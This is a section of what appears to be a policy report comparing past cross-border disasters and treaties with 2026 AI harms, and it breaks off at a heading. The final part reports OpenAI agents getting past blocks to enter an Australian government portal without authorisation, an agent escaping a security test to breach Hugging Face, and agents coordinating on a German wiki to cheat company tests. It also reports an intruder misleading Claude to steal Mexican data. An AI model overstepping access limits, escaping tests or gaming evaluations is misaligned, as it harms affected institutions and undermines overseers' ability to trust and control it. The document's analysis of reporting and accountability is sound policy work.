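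Aviation differs from the factory example because an airline crossing five countries needs all five to use compatible radio procedures and maps, and a country that adopts its own system mostly inconveniences itself. Countries did have conflicting interests over who could fly where. The United States wanted airlines to compete freely, while Britain wanted an international body to regulate routes and capacity. They couldn't resolve this in Chicago, so they left most commercial rights to later agreements between pairs of countries, which kept the dispute from blocking the technical rules.

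The 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation is a counterexample to the claim that visible cross-border harm is *necessary* for common standards. It doesn't show that governments will regulate a danger nobody has experienced, because planes had been crashing for decades and many countries already had safety rules. The 1919 Paris Convention had also contained technical rules for international flight.

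### Did the ozone hole produce the Montreal Protocol?

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer on 22 March 1985, before British scientists published their discovery of severe ozone loss over Antarctica, the "ozone hole," in *Nature* that May. The convention mainly committed its members to research and cooperation and did not require them to cut CFCs.

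In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, industrial countries agreed to halve their CFC use by the end of the century. The ozone hole had been famous for two years when they signed, and historians disagree about how much it influenced the agreement.

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, argues in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the Antarctic ozone hole wasn't a factor in the Montreal Protocol talks. Existing models couldn't explain the hole, and delegates worked from predictions of gradual worldwide ozone loss. The timing partly supports him, since the aircraft expedition that found strong evidence linking the hole to chlorine announced its results about two weeks after the signing. Karen Litfin argues in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that the hole changed the talks anyway, because it made precaution seem reasonable before scientists had explained the hole.

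Litfin's account seems the more plausible description of the politics, since delegates can exclude a topic from their calculations and still know that it alarms voters and ministers at home. But even if the ozone hole was decisive, it was a visible warning of future harm, and governments acted on it before they had proof of its cause. It doesn't meet the definition of transboundary visibility used here, because no country had traced damage on its own territory to CFCs from another.

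Low costs helped too. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, announced in 1986 that it would support international limits. Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) compares estimates of two treaties' costs and benefits for the United States. For the Montreal Protocol, the estimates were $21 billion in costs and more than $3.5 trillion in benefits, mostly from fewer deaths from skin cancer. Even if the United States had made the cuts alone, its estimated gain was more than $1.3 trillion, so the government had good reason to limit CFCs whatever other countries did. For the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, the estimates were $325 billion in costs and $12 billion in benefits. These figures depend on contestable choices, such as how to value a life saved in the distant future, but the difference between the treaties is very large.

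Visible harm may have mattered more afterward. By 1990 scientists had firmly tied the ozone hole to CFCs, and that year governments agreed to phase the chemicals out entirely by 2000.

### Acid rain: measuring the harm after signing the treaty

In the late 1960s the Swedish scientist Svante Odén argued that sulphur from other countries was acidifying Scandinavian lakes. The dead fish were easy to see, but Britain and West Germany, two of the suspected sources, doubted that their power plants were responsible. Governments nevertheless signed the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution in 1979, though it required no emissions cuts. The Soviet Union supported it partly because it wanted a project for East-West cooperation.

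The convention's most useful feature was EMEP, a shared European monitoring program that had started two years earlier. The treaty gave it a legal basis, and a protocol in 1984 secured its funding. Stations in many countries measured pollution in air and rain using common methods, governments reported their emissions, and modelers used weather data to calculate where the sulphur went. In simplified form, the calculation is

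$$D_j = b_j + \sum_i a_{ij}E_i$$

where $D_j$ is the sulphur that lands in country $j$, $E_i$ is what country $i$ emits, $a_{ij}$ is the share of those emissions that lands in $j$, and $b_j$ is sulphur from natural or unidentified sources.

Suppose a large country emits 2,000 units of pollution and 5% of them land in a small neighbor. The neighbor emits 100 units, half of which fall at home, and it gets 30 from unidentified sources. Its total is 100 + 50 + 30 = 180. Closing every power plant it has would remove only 50. A 30% cut by the large country would remove another 30. With a table of such numbers for every pair of countries, a government could see how much of its pollution came from abroad and whom to ask for help.

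Politics still shaped the first binding cuts more than evidence of where each country's pollution landed. West Germany began supporting cuts in 1982 after reports that its own forests were dying. In 1985, 21 countries signed a protocol to reduce sulphur emissions, or their flow across borders, by at least 30% from 1980 levels by 1993. The percentage was the same for every country, however much damage its emissions did. Britain and the United States did not join.

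A second sulphur protocol, in 1994, used the measurements much more directly. Negotiators combined EMEP's calculations with maps of how much acid different ecosystems could tolerate, and set different targets for different countries.

Acid rain is consistent with the claim that visible harm is necessary for agreement, because the harm was visible before the treaty. The case also shows that the five steps can happen out of order. Governments set up a forum while they were still arguing about attribution, and the forum then produced the evidence that made stricter rules possible. This is encouraging for problems where the source is hard to trace, if the suspected source countries agree to report their own emissions.

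### Which governments push for rules?

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's *The Interest-Based Explanation of International Environmental Policy* (1994) uses two factors to predict which governments will want strict rules: how badly a problem hurts a country, and how much it would cost that country to reduce its own pollution.

| | Low cost of cutting pollution | High cost of cutting pollution |
|---|---|---|
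| Low vulnerability | Bystander | Dragger |
| High vulnerability | Pusher | Intermediate |

In Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's model, pushers want strict rules and draggers resist them. Bystanders have little at stake either way, and intermediates want the problem solved but worry about the cost. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta tested the model on the 1985 sulphur protocol and the Montreal Protocol, and found that it largely fit the positions governments took. In the sulphur talks, Sweden and Norway were pushers. Britain was a dragger; the wind carried much of its pollution out to sea, and cleaning up its old coal plants was expensive.

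The model helps explain why visibility is often not enough. Visible harm can convince a government that its country is vulnerable, but it doesn't make acting less expensive. A dragger that discovers it is vulnerable becomes an intermediate, still worried about cost. It takes a cheap substitute or a payment from other countries to make it a pusher.

Governments may also hold these positions because of domestic lobbies rather than national costs. The model also leaves out power. Oatley and Nabors argue that American market power was enough to make Japan accept the 1988 banking accord, without any change in Japan's vulnerability.

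### Two lists of conditions for agreement

Two recent analyses of possible AI crises look for the conditions that let past shocks produce international rules. The Option Space lists five: existing institutions, clear attribution, transnational harm, political alignment and available solutions. Wilkinson and colleagues list four, which they say came together in the financial crisis of 2007–08:

- symmetric harm, meaning that all the major powers suffer
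- institutions that already have the capacity to act
- epistemic clarity, meaning a shared understanding of what went wrong
- concentrated authority, meaning that a few officials can decide quickly

Both lists include institutions, and attribution roughly corresponds to epistemic clarity, although epistemic clarity is broader. Investigators can know who launched an attack, as with WannaCry, without governments agreeing on which failure to fix.

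Their main disagreement is about harm. The harm from Chernobyl clearly crossed borders, but it was not symmetric, since the Soviet Union suffered far more than any other country and the United States suffered almost nothing. Treaties followed anyway, so a duty to warn can't depend on symmetry. Symmetry is more convincing as a condition for standards like Basel III, which require governments to impose costs on their own industries. Even there it isn't sufficient, because COVID-19 killed huge numbers of people in every major power and comparable standards did not follow.

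"Political alignment" is the weakest item on either list. If it means that governments already want an agreement, it nearly restates the outcome it is supposed to explain. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's version is better because a researcher can estimate vulnerability and costs before negotiations begin. "Available solutions" is a useful condition missing from Wilkinson and colleagues' four, although they recommend drafting treaty texts before a crisis. The 1985 guidelines on nuclear accidents and the unfinished pandemic annex suggest this is good advice.

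### Scoring the cases

The table below gives a rough judgment of how each case scored on the five steps at the time of its main result. Where no harm crossed a border, steps 2 and 3 refer to what outsiders knew about the accident itself.

| Case | 1. Harm crossed border | 2. Outsiders detected it | 3. Traced to cause and source | 4. Powerful states exposed | 5. Forum able to act | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
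| Trail smelter, 1926–41 | Yes | Yes | Yes, slowly | Yes | Temporary tribunal | Compensation and controls on one plant |
| Aviation, 1944 | No | No accident | No accident | Yes | Yes | Common technical standards |
| Kyshtym, 1957 | No | No | No | No | Barely | None |
| Herstatt, 1974 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Standing committee |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Voluntary reviews |
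| Acid rain, 1979–85 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Framework treaty, then binding cuts |
| Ozone, 1985–87 | Mostly predicted | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Framework treaty, then binding cuts |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Treaties on warning and assistance |
| Climate change, since 1992 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Treaties with weak obligations |
| SARS, 2003 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Reporting duty and capacity standards |
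| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Stricter bank standards |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Traces | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Non-binding declaration |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Weak | No new binding rules |
| COVID-19, from 2020 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Weakened | Amended regulations, agreement not in force |

Only Chernobyl and SARS clearly satisfy every step, and in both cases the central result was a duty to report. The most expensive common standards, on bank capital, CFCs and sulphur, came from cases where the harm was incompletely traced or had many sources. One possible reason is that a country hurt by a single foreign source mainly wants a warning, compensation or the source shut down, while a common standard appeals more to governments that see their own industries as part of the problem. If so, tracing harm clearly to one foreign source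 may help establish notification duties more than common standards. SARS fits this pattern imperfectly, because the 2005 regulations also set capacity standards.

### Why famous cases mislead

Fourteen hand-picked cases can't show how often visible harm leads to agreement. The political scientist Barbara Geddes described the general problem in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990). Researchers who pick cases because of their outcome can easily mistake a feature common among those cases for a cause of the outcome.

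Suppose 40 disasters have caused visible cross-border harm, and 8 of them led to an agreement, a rate of 20%. Historians write about 7 of those 8, because treaties leave archives and anniversaries, but about only 3 of the 32 that did not lead to an agreement. Someone reading the histories finds 7 agreements in 10 disasters and concludes that the rate is 70%. The true rate for problems without visible harm might also be 20%, in which case visibility would make no difference to the chance of an agreement.

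Both lists of conditions have this problem. The Option Space chose well-documented cases that people often mention in debates about AI. It notes that governments negotiated the Antarctic Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty before any major disaster, but doesn't analyze either treaty. Wilkinson and colleagues deliberately included a failure, COVID-19, which is an improvement. But their three case studies are all crises. Without a comparison to agreements reached in calmer times, they can't support the paper's claim that durable regimes rarely emerge through foresight alone.

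In 1997, smoke from forest and peat fires in Indonesia covered Singapore and much of Malaysia. People could see and smell it, satellites showed where the fires were, and the affected governments already belonged to the same regional organization, ASEAN. Its members signed a treaty on haze in 2002, but Indonesia, the main source, did not ratify it until 2014, and severe haze returned in 2015.

A fairer sample would start from a list compiled without regard to what governments did next, such as every nuclear accident above a certain severity or every failed bank with large foreign debts. Researchers would also need a list of comparable hazards that hadn't yet hurt anyone abroad. That list is much harder to compile, because a danger that never caused an accident and never led to a treaty may leave no record.

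## Why many AI harms are hard to see or trace across borders

The isotopes in Swedish air filters could only have come from a reactor, and Herstatt's creditors could look up what it owed them. Some AI harms are just as plain, such as the fake images of real people that users made with the chatbot Grok. Many others are harder to detect or trace. AI may add a little to a problem every country already has, so nobody notices the increase (step 2 of the five). Experts may notice a problem but disagree about whether AI caused it, or investigators may know AI was involved but not who is responsible (both step 3).

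### Small additions to common harms

Suppose a country has about 10,000 cases a year of some harm, such as a type of fraud or mental illness, and AI adds 100. The count already varies by chance from year to year. If the cases are independent, the typical random variation (the standard deviation) is about the square root of 10,000, or 100, which is as large as the increase from AI. A count of 10,100 therefore looks like an ordinary year, and officials have no reason to investigate.

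Now suppose 50 such countries add up their figures. They expect 500,000 cases and AI adds 5,000. The random variation of the total is the square root of 500,000, or about 707, so the extra cases are about seven times the random variation. Chance almost never produces a difference that large. For $n$ countries the ratio is

$$\frac{100n}{\sqrt{10{,}000n}} = \sqrt{n}$$

because the extra cases grow in proportion to the number of countries, while random variation grows only with its square root. Each government alone has nothing to report, but together they have strong evidence that something changed.

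This works only if the countries count the same thing. If ten of the 50 adopt a narrower definition that cuts their counts by 5%, the total falls by 5,000 and the AI effect disappears. A broader definition could make an effect appear where there is none. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in company data. OpenAI has published the share of its users who show signs of certain mental health emergencies. Anthropic measured the share of conversations with "disempowerment potential," roughly the potential to undermine a user's own judgment, and found a severe form in fewer than one in 1,000. These figures can't be added together because one is a share of users and the other a share of conversations, and the two categories only partly overlap.

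Common definitions don't identify the cause of a change in the counts. The calculation assumes that each country's counts vary independently, but a recession or a new diagnostic manual can affect all 50 countries at once. If shared causes typically move the counts by 1% a year, they move the total by 5,000, as much as AI does, and adding more countries doesn't help. Researchers would then need a comparison, for example between regions that adopted an AI product at different times.

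A new disease is much easier to notice than many AI harms because it has no earlier cases to blend in with. SARS was hard to distinguish from ordinary influenza until laboratories found the virus, but once doctors could recognize it, a single case in a new country was enough to cause alarm. A fraud or delusion to which AI contributed may look like any other, and there may never be a test that tells them apart.

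Some AI harms are continuing, small for each person and spread over many people, with no clear start or single event to report. Gomez and colleagues, who tested reporting criteria against ten AI incidents, call this kind of harm a "standing condition." It is unlikely to become a focusing event because the public and policymakers don't suddenly learn of it on a particular day. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) compares slow, diffuse AI harms to environmental degradation and expects sudden crises to give governments a stronger reason to coordinate.

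### Did the chatbot cause the psychosis?

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions, and mania is a state of abnormally high energy and mood. Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million. At that figure, 0.07% would be about 560,000 people, roughly 70 times the number of SARS cases. The estimate does not measure how many of them the chatbot harmed.

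The estimate doesn't show whether the chatbot caused the symptoms. OpenAI points out that mental health symptoms exist in every society, so any product with 800 million users will have many who are ill for other reasons. To blame the chatbot, researchers would need to know how many of these people would have had the same symptoms without it. The illness could also cause the chatbot use, since someone who is becoming psychotic may start talking to a chatbot for hours.

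Some of the people OpenAI counted may not be ill, because the company accepts some false alarms to miss fewer real cases. If 2 in every 10,000 users had symptoms, and the detection system caught both but wrongly flagged 5 others, OpenAI would report 0.07%, and five of every seven flagged users would be healthy. The system also can't catch ill users who write nothing alarming. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially.

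*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyzed 185 accounts from users, relatives and others. Delusions were clearly present in 102 of them, and in 50 of those the chatbot had affirmed the false belief. Affirming a false belief could plausibly make a delusion worse, but the study doesn't settle whether it did. People who respond to a survey about chatbot harm aren't typical users, and about a third of the accounts mentioned earlier mental illness.

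*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* searched patients' health records instead. Chatbot conversations that worsened psychosis were most common among patients in their first episode. Many cases followed the release of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with a documented tendency to flatter users and agree with them. The timing suggests the model may have contributed, but doctors may also have started asking about chatbots around then, and the paper states that the study's design can't establish causation. The paper also describes its prevalence estimate of 0.013% as converging with OpenAI's figures, but this is weak support because the study counted cases in the records of patients with a psychosis diagnosis, while OpenAI looked for signs in users' messages.

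*An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) uses the term "AI-associated psychosis" because nobody has yet established that AI causes the psychosis. Chatbots probably make some people's delusions worse, but there is no good estimate of how many. The French thyroid patients had the same difficulty proving a cause after Chernobyl. A foreign government knows even less about these cases than France knew about its fallout, because OpenAI published only a worldwide figure. A health minister in Peru can't tell from it how many of the 560,000 people live in Peru.

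### Strong persuasion in experiments, weak persuasion in daily use

Governments also worry that a foreign power could use chatbots to change their citizens' political views. The evidence for this depends heavily on the setting. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 18,978 conversations. In these experiments, AI systems changed people's minds more than championship debaters and professional canvassers did, and were nearly three times as effective as canvassers at raising real money for charity.

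People in those experiments had agreed to a conversation with someone trying to persuade them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to a hidden campaign. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up, another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

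Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't make users sit through an argument.

If this holds more generally, the most effective form of AI persuasion is also the easiest for its target to notice. But even a shift of 1 percentage point among 5 million users would be 50,000 people, which could decide a close referendum. Because of the dilution problem, that shift would be too small to detect in a normal poll of 1,000 people, which has a margin of error of about 3 points. The experiment also covered only one policy, and covert persuasion might work better on subjects that users bring up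 more often.

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the persuasive power found in studies hasn't shown up in the real world, even though every campaign and intelligence agency has access to it. This absence alone is weak evidence against hidden campaigns, since a good one would leave few traces. But an eight-week experiment gives a separate reason to expect small effects.

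A government that accused a rival of covert persuasion could cite Hackenburg and colleagues, and the rival could cite the eight-week experiment in response. As with the origin of COVID-19, each side could find experts to support the position it already preferred.

### Four questions for investigators

Even when everyone agrees that a harm occurred, investigators have four separate questions to answer:

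1. Was AI involved?
2. Which model was it?
3. Who directed it?
4. Which state answers for it?

Once outsiders knew which reactor had exploded at Chernobyl, they also knew who ran it and which government was responsible, because a reactor stays in one place. Identifying the AI model used to cause harm doesn't show which country its user was in, because someone in one country can use a model from a second country to harm people in a third.

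A breach of nine Mexican government bodies shows how much investigators can find out about an AI-assisted attack. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown intruder used commercial AI tools to break into their networks. The cybersecurity startup Gambit Security published its findings in February and a technical report in April. According to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government and private citizen records*, the stolen data included 195 million identities and tax records.

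AI was clearly involved in the theft of Mexican data. Gambit found the intruder's conversations with Anthropic's Claude in publicly accessible material, according to a Bloomberg report in The Star, *Hacker used Anthropic’s Claude to steal Mexican data trove* (2026). Trend Micro, another security company, independently found the same campaign. Its *Vibe Hacking* describes how the intruder's poorly secured server exposed the conversations to outsiders.

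Dragos' *AI in the Breach* covers the part of the campaign aimed at the water utility in Monterrey. Dragos, which specializes in industrial cybersecurity, examined more than 350 files, most of them scripts written by AI. It found no evidence that the intruder moved from the utility's office network into the systems that run its equipment.

How much difference the AI made is less certain. Dragos concluded that the methods were already well known and that AI made them much faster to use. Trend Micro found that a human supervised the AI and corrected it when it went off course. A skilled team might have managed the same breach without AI, but would probably have needed more time.

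Investigators identified the models used in the intrusion. Claude did most of the technical work. Dragos found that OpenAI's GPT models processed the data the intruder collected, while OpenAI said its tools had refused requests that violated its policies. Both could be true, since a model may refuse some requests and carry out others that look harmless. In a separate campaign against financial companies in Brazil, Trend Micro found clear signs of AI use but couldn't tell which model the attackers had used.

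**Nobody has publicly identified who directed the breach.** Bloomberg describes a single hacker and Live Science a small group. Trend Micro thinks the intruder speaks Spanish, Gambit's researchers doubt that a foreign government was involved, and Dragos found no link to any group it already tracked. An attacker's skill used to give investigators a clue, because only well-funded teams could run complex operations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that this clue is no longer reliable, since AI now lets individuals run campaigns that recently required many experts.

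**The responsible state is therefore unknown too.** It could be the country where the intruder was working. Someone could also blame the United States, where both AI companies are based, or Mexico itself for leaving its systems exposed. If the intruder was in Mexico, the main foreign contribution may have been the AI. The International Law Commission's articles probably don't help, because stolen tax records are not an obvious physical consequence.

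The law is unclear even when the model's developer is known. Tran describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal. The claim went no further, but it raised the questions of which country's courts should hear it and whose law should apply. In another of Tran's examples, a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an open model from the United States. If the chatbot gives harmful advice, the local company is the obvious party to hold liable, but the American developer's responsibility remains unsettled.

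The table compares the Mexican breach with Chernobyl, replacing "AI" with "a reactor" where necessary.

| Question | Chernobyl | Mexican breach |
|---|---|---|
| Was the technology involved? | Yes, as the isotopes showed | Yes, as the conversations and scripts showed |
| Which reactor or model? | One of five sites, until Moscow named it | Mainly Claude, with GPT models |
| Who directed it? | The Soviet state | Unknown |
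| Which state answers for it? | The Soviet Union | Unsettled |

Some of the victims also disputed that anyone had breached their systems. Mexico's tax authority said it had checked its access logs and found no evidence of a breach. The electoral institute said it had found no unauthorized access in recent months, and the state of Jalisco denied that it was a victim. Denials like these are hard for other governments to check. When French officials played down Chernobyl's fallout, neighboring countries had their own measurements, but no neighbor of Mexico has instruments that would detect the theft of its tax records.

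Such events are also difficult to count. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's public monitor of AI incidents has one entry for the government breach, *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026), and another for the utility, *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026). Both were part of the same campaign, so adding up entries would count it twice.

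### Companies hold the logs

AI harms can sometimes be easier to trace than pollution, because AI systems often leave detailed records. Sulphur from a British power plant looks much like sulphur from a German one by the time it reaches a Norwegian lake. But when someone uses a model on a company's servers, the company can record the account, the time and the full text of every request. The conversations in the Mexican case showed what the intruder wanted, how they misled Claude about the purpose of the work, and when Claude refused.

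A company with this information can sometimes also identify the user. In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic attributed one operation to Russian espionage and identified more than 20 organizations among the operation's targets, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Tracing some AI harms could therefore be faster and more certain than tracing the Trail smelter's pollution was.

The companies hold these logs, so the company whose product contributed to the harm has the best evidence of it. Gambit and Trend Micro could read the Mexican conversations only because the intruder was careless. Had the intruder been more careful, Mexican investigators would have depended on Anthropic and OpenAI to cooperate, or on a legal request to the United States.

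Both companies banned the accounts involved and have good reasons to stop criminals from using their products, but they have less reason to publicize embarrassing failures. Anthropic describes its published cases as the most notable and novel ones, so readers can't use them to estimate how common misuse is.

An AI company's logs identify accounts, which may not belong to the people using them. Anthropic describes extortionists who stole an AI access key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. During that time, the logs would have pointed first to the victim. If someone downloads an open model and runs it on their own computer, no AI company has a log of what they did. Attackers who worry about being traced therefore have a reason to choose open models.

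Access to logs would also help with diffuse and disputed harms. The health-record study calls for research that follows patients over time and includes their chat logs, which might show whether a delusion began before the conversations did. With agreed categories, companies could also report cases by country, making it possible to pool the data. But people tell chatbots very private things, and a government with routine access to the logs could use them to monitor its critics. Independent researchers could instead check a company's counts on its premises, without taking any conversations off site.

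With acid rain, monitoring stations could check the emissions that governments reported. Outsiders have no comparable way to check OpenAI's 0.07%.

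## AI failures that crossed borders in 2026 and how governments responded

Two AI failures led to international disputes in 2026. In January, people in many countries used the chatbot Grok to make sexualized images of real people, and anyone could see the results. In June, an AI agent run by OpenAI got into an Australian government website without permission. An agent is a system that uses websites and software to carry out tasks with little human direction. Australia learned of the intrusion twelve weeks later, from an email OpenAI sent. Grok did far more harm, and far more people saw it, but governments responded mainly with existing laws. Australia is planning a new regulator because of the agent's intrusion, which hurt nobody as far as officials can tell.

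### Grok's images were easy to count

In late December 2025, users discovered that Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's AI company xAI runs inside his social network X, would edit photographs of real people to undress them. Many users did this in public by replying to someone's photo with an instruction, and Grok's account posted the altered picture underneath. *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like*, an early 2026 essay in Just Security, puts the output at thousands of nonconsensual images an hour, some of them of minors.

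Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, examined the images Grok's account posted during 24 hours on 5 and 6 January and found that about 6,700 an hour were sexually suggestive or undressed someone, Bloomberg reported. Five other leading websites for such material averaged 79 an hour. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualized images in 11 days, or some 11,400 an hour. The two estimates use different samples and definitions, and neither measures the number of victims, since one woman could appear in hundreds of pictures.

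Victims also found the images themselves. A musician in Rio de Janeiro told Reuters that users had got Grok to undress her in a photo she had posted at New Year. Because the pictures carried the name of the account that had made them, outsiders could detect the harm and trace it to Grok within minutes, without comparing the number of cases with the previous year's. They could often also see which user had requested a picture, although many accounts are anonymous.

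### A dozen separate responses

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia a day later. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act. France widened an existing inquiry into X, and police raided the company's Paris offices. India demanded compliance reports, and Brazil's chief prosecutor gave X five days to stop the images or face legal action. The European Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents about Grok, and 57 members of the European Parliament called for a ban on "nudification" tools. California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter, and US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores.

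X announced on 14 January that Grok's account would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for any user worldwide. It also said it would block the creation of similar images in countries where they were illegal. Just Security describes this as doing the minimum required, country by country, which is accurate about the country-by-country block but a little harsh on the worldwide restriction. Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, both after receiving assurances from X.

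This produced no common international standard in the weeks that followed. The closest equivalent was the European Union's existing law for online platforms, which covers 27 countries.

Just Security blames missing infrastructure rather than a lack of political will. It says governments had no diplomatic channel for responding quickly together, except for special purposes such as police cooperation on cybercrime. A channel might have helped, but this explanation leaves out how much each government could do alone. X has users and business in all of these countries, so Indonesia could block Grok without US permission. The Washington State farmers downwind of the Trail smelter had no similar way to keep out its fumes.

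A company can also switch off a software feature for users in one country and leave it on elsewhere, whereas a filter on a factory chimney cleans the smoke for everyone downwind. Once a government has got a feature switched off for its own users, it has less reason to negotiate a rule that protects people in other countries.

A national block doesn't remove all the harm. Suppose users make 1,000 images a day of women in one country, 700 from inside the country and 300 from abroad. A perfect block would stop the 700, but the other 300 would still appear on the internet, where the women's neighbors and employers could see them. Only rules in the countries where those images are made, or a worldwide restriction by the company, would stop the rest.

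A common rule on Grok's altered images would have been harder to write than the outrage made it seem. Just Security calls Grok an easy case because no country protects sexual images of children as free expression, but that reason covers only the images of children. Most of the other images showed adults, and countries differ about which altered pictures of adults are illegal.

### The intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal

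Services Australia, the agency that runs Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, had a public website with statistics on subjects such as medical spending. In New York, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described an incident involving the site (*Press conference*, 2026, transcript dated 24 September). He said that on 18 June OpenAI's research team was using an internal model to look up public spending on medicines. By his account, the agent was repeatedly blocked, tried other ways to get the information and gained unauthorized access.

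Some press accounts differ on the date of the intrusion. An Associated Press story of 24 September, carried in AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), reports the prime minister as saying 18 July. That is probably a slip, because the transcript and the agency's November report both give June. Government documents that ministers tabled in parliament on 23 November also support June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses those documents to reconstruct the events almost hour by hour, and puts the intrusion in the early morning of 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

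| Australian date, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 a.m. | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Staff find the email during a daily check |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness and informs the national cyber security center |
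| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing |
| 24 September | Albanese makes the incident public |

The agent read both public and non-public files and wrote at least one small test file to the server. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no sign that the agent accessed patient records, personal information or passwords. Officials have said much the same. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the information "not particularly sensitive", and the government later published it. The agent also reached three other Australian government systems that month, according to a Guardian report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

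Albanese complained about both the delay and the form of the notice. OpenAI had known about the breach for about four weeks before it emailed an address meant for security tips from the public, even though it had better contacts. Marles had been in California in early September to meet OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and discuss working together (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push*). OpenAI's security team had already recorded the breach by then, though Altman may not have known about it. When Albanese raised the matter, Altman accepted that the company had handled it badly, and OpenAI apologized publicly a few days later.

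The Australian government was also slow. The email sat unread for almost 36 hours, and news of it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the government's AI Safety Institute. Information Age reports that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. Two weeks passed between the email and the public announcement. Albanese said officials needed the time to establish the facts, which is plausible, since they weren't confident they knew what the agent had done until the technical briefing on 22 September.

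### Hugging Face and the German wiki

Two other incidents involving OpenAI's agents came to light before the Australian one, and in both of them outsiders noticed first.

In July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced that an AI-led attack had breached part of its systems. The company had detected the attack itself, with help from its own AI tools, but didn't know which model was responsible. About a week later, OpenAI said that the attacker was one of its agents, which had escaped from a security test (Scientific American, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*). Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York, so this was largely an accident by one American company that harmed another.

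The other incident took place on a little-used German-language wiki about programming. Over roughly two months, OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits there to swap advice on cheating in tests the company was giving them. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, documented the activity. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, and the edits stopped abruptly after visitors with addresses linked to the company looked at the site. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, writes that OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it in September. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

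OpenAI publicly defended itself by saying that the industry lacked a clear standard for reporting "misalignment", its term for AI behavior that its developers did not intend. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* also quotes the company as saying that its own disclosure practices needed to expand. The defense has some merit in the United States, where no law required a report, but less in Europe, where the EU's AI Act already required reports of serious incidents. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but wouldn't say when. After the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them said the company refused to answer.

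These incidents may explain how the Australian intrusion came to light. OpenAI found it in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", as quoted by Information Age. The review had identified the portal by 12 August, three weeks after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face breach. That breach may well have prompted the review. OpenAI emailed Australia within days of the Reuters story about the wiki. The timing could be a coincidence, but it is also what one would expect from a company that had just learned how bad it looks to stay silent until someone else breaks the story.

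Outsiders still had limited access to the evidence after disclosure. OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research to examine the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI set the terms, limited the inquiry to about a week of events and gave the researchers a few days in its offices. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford told Nolan that these terms made an independent investigation impossible.

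### Forsmark and the Medicare portal compared

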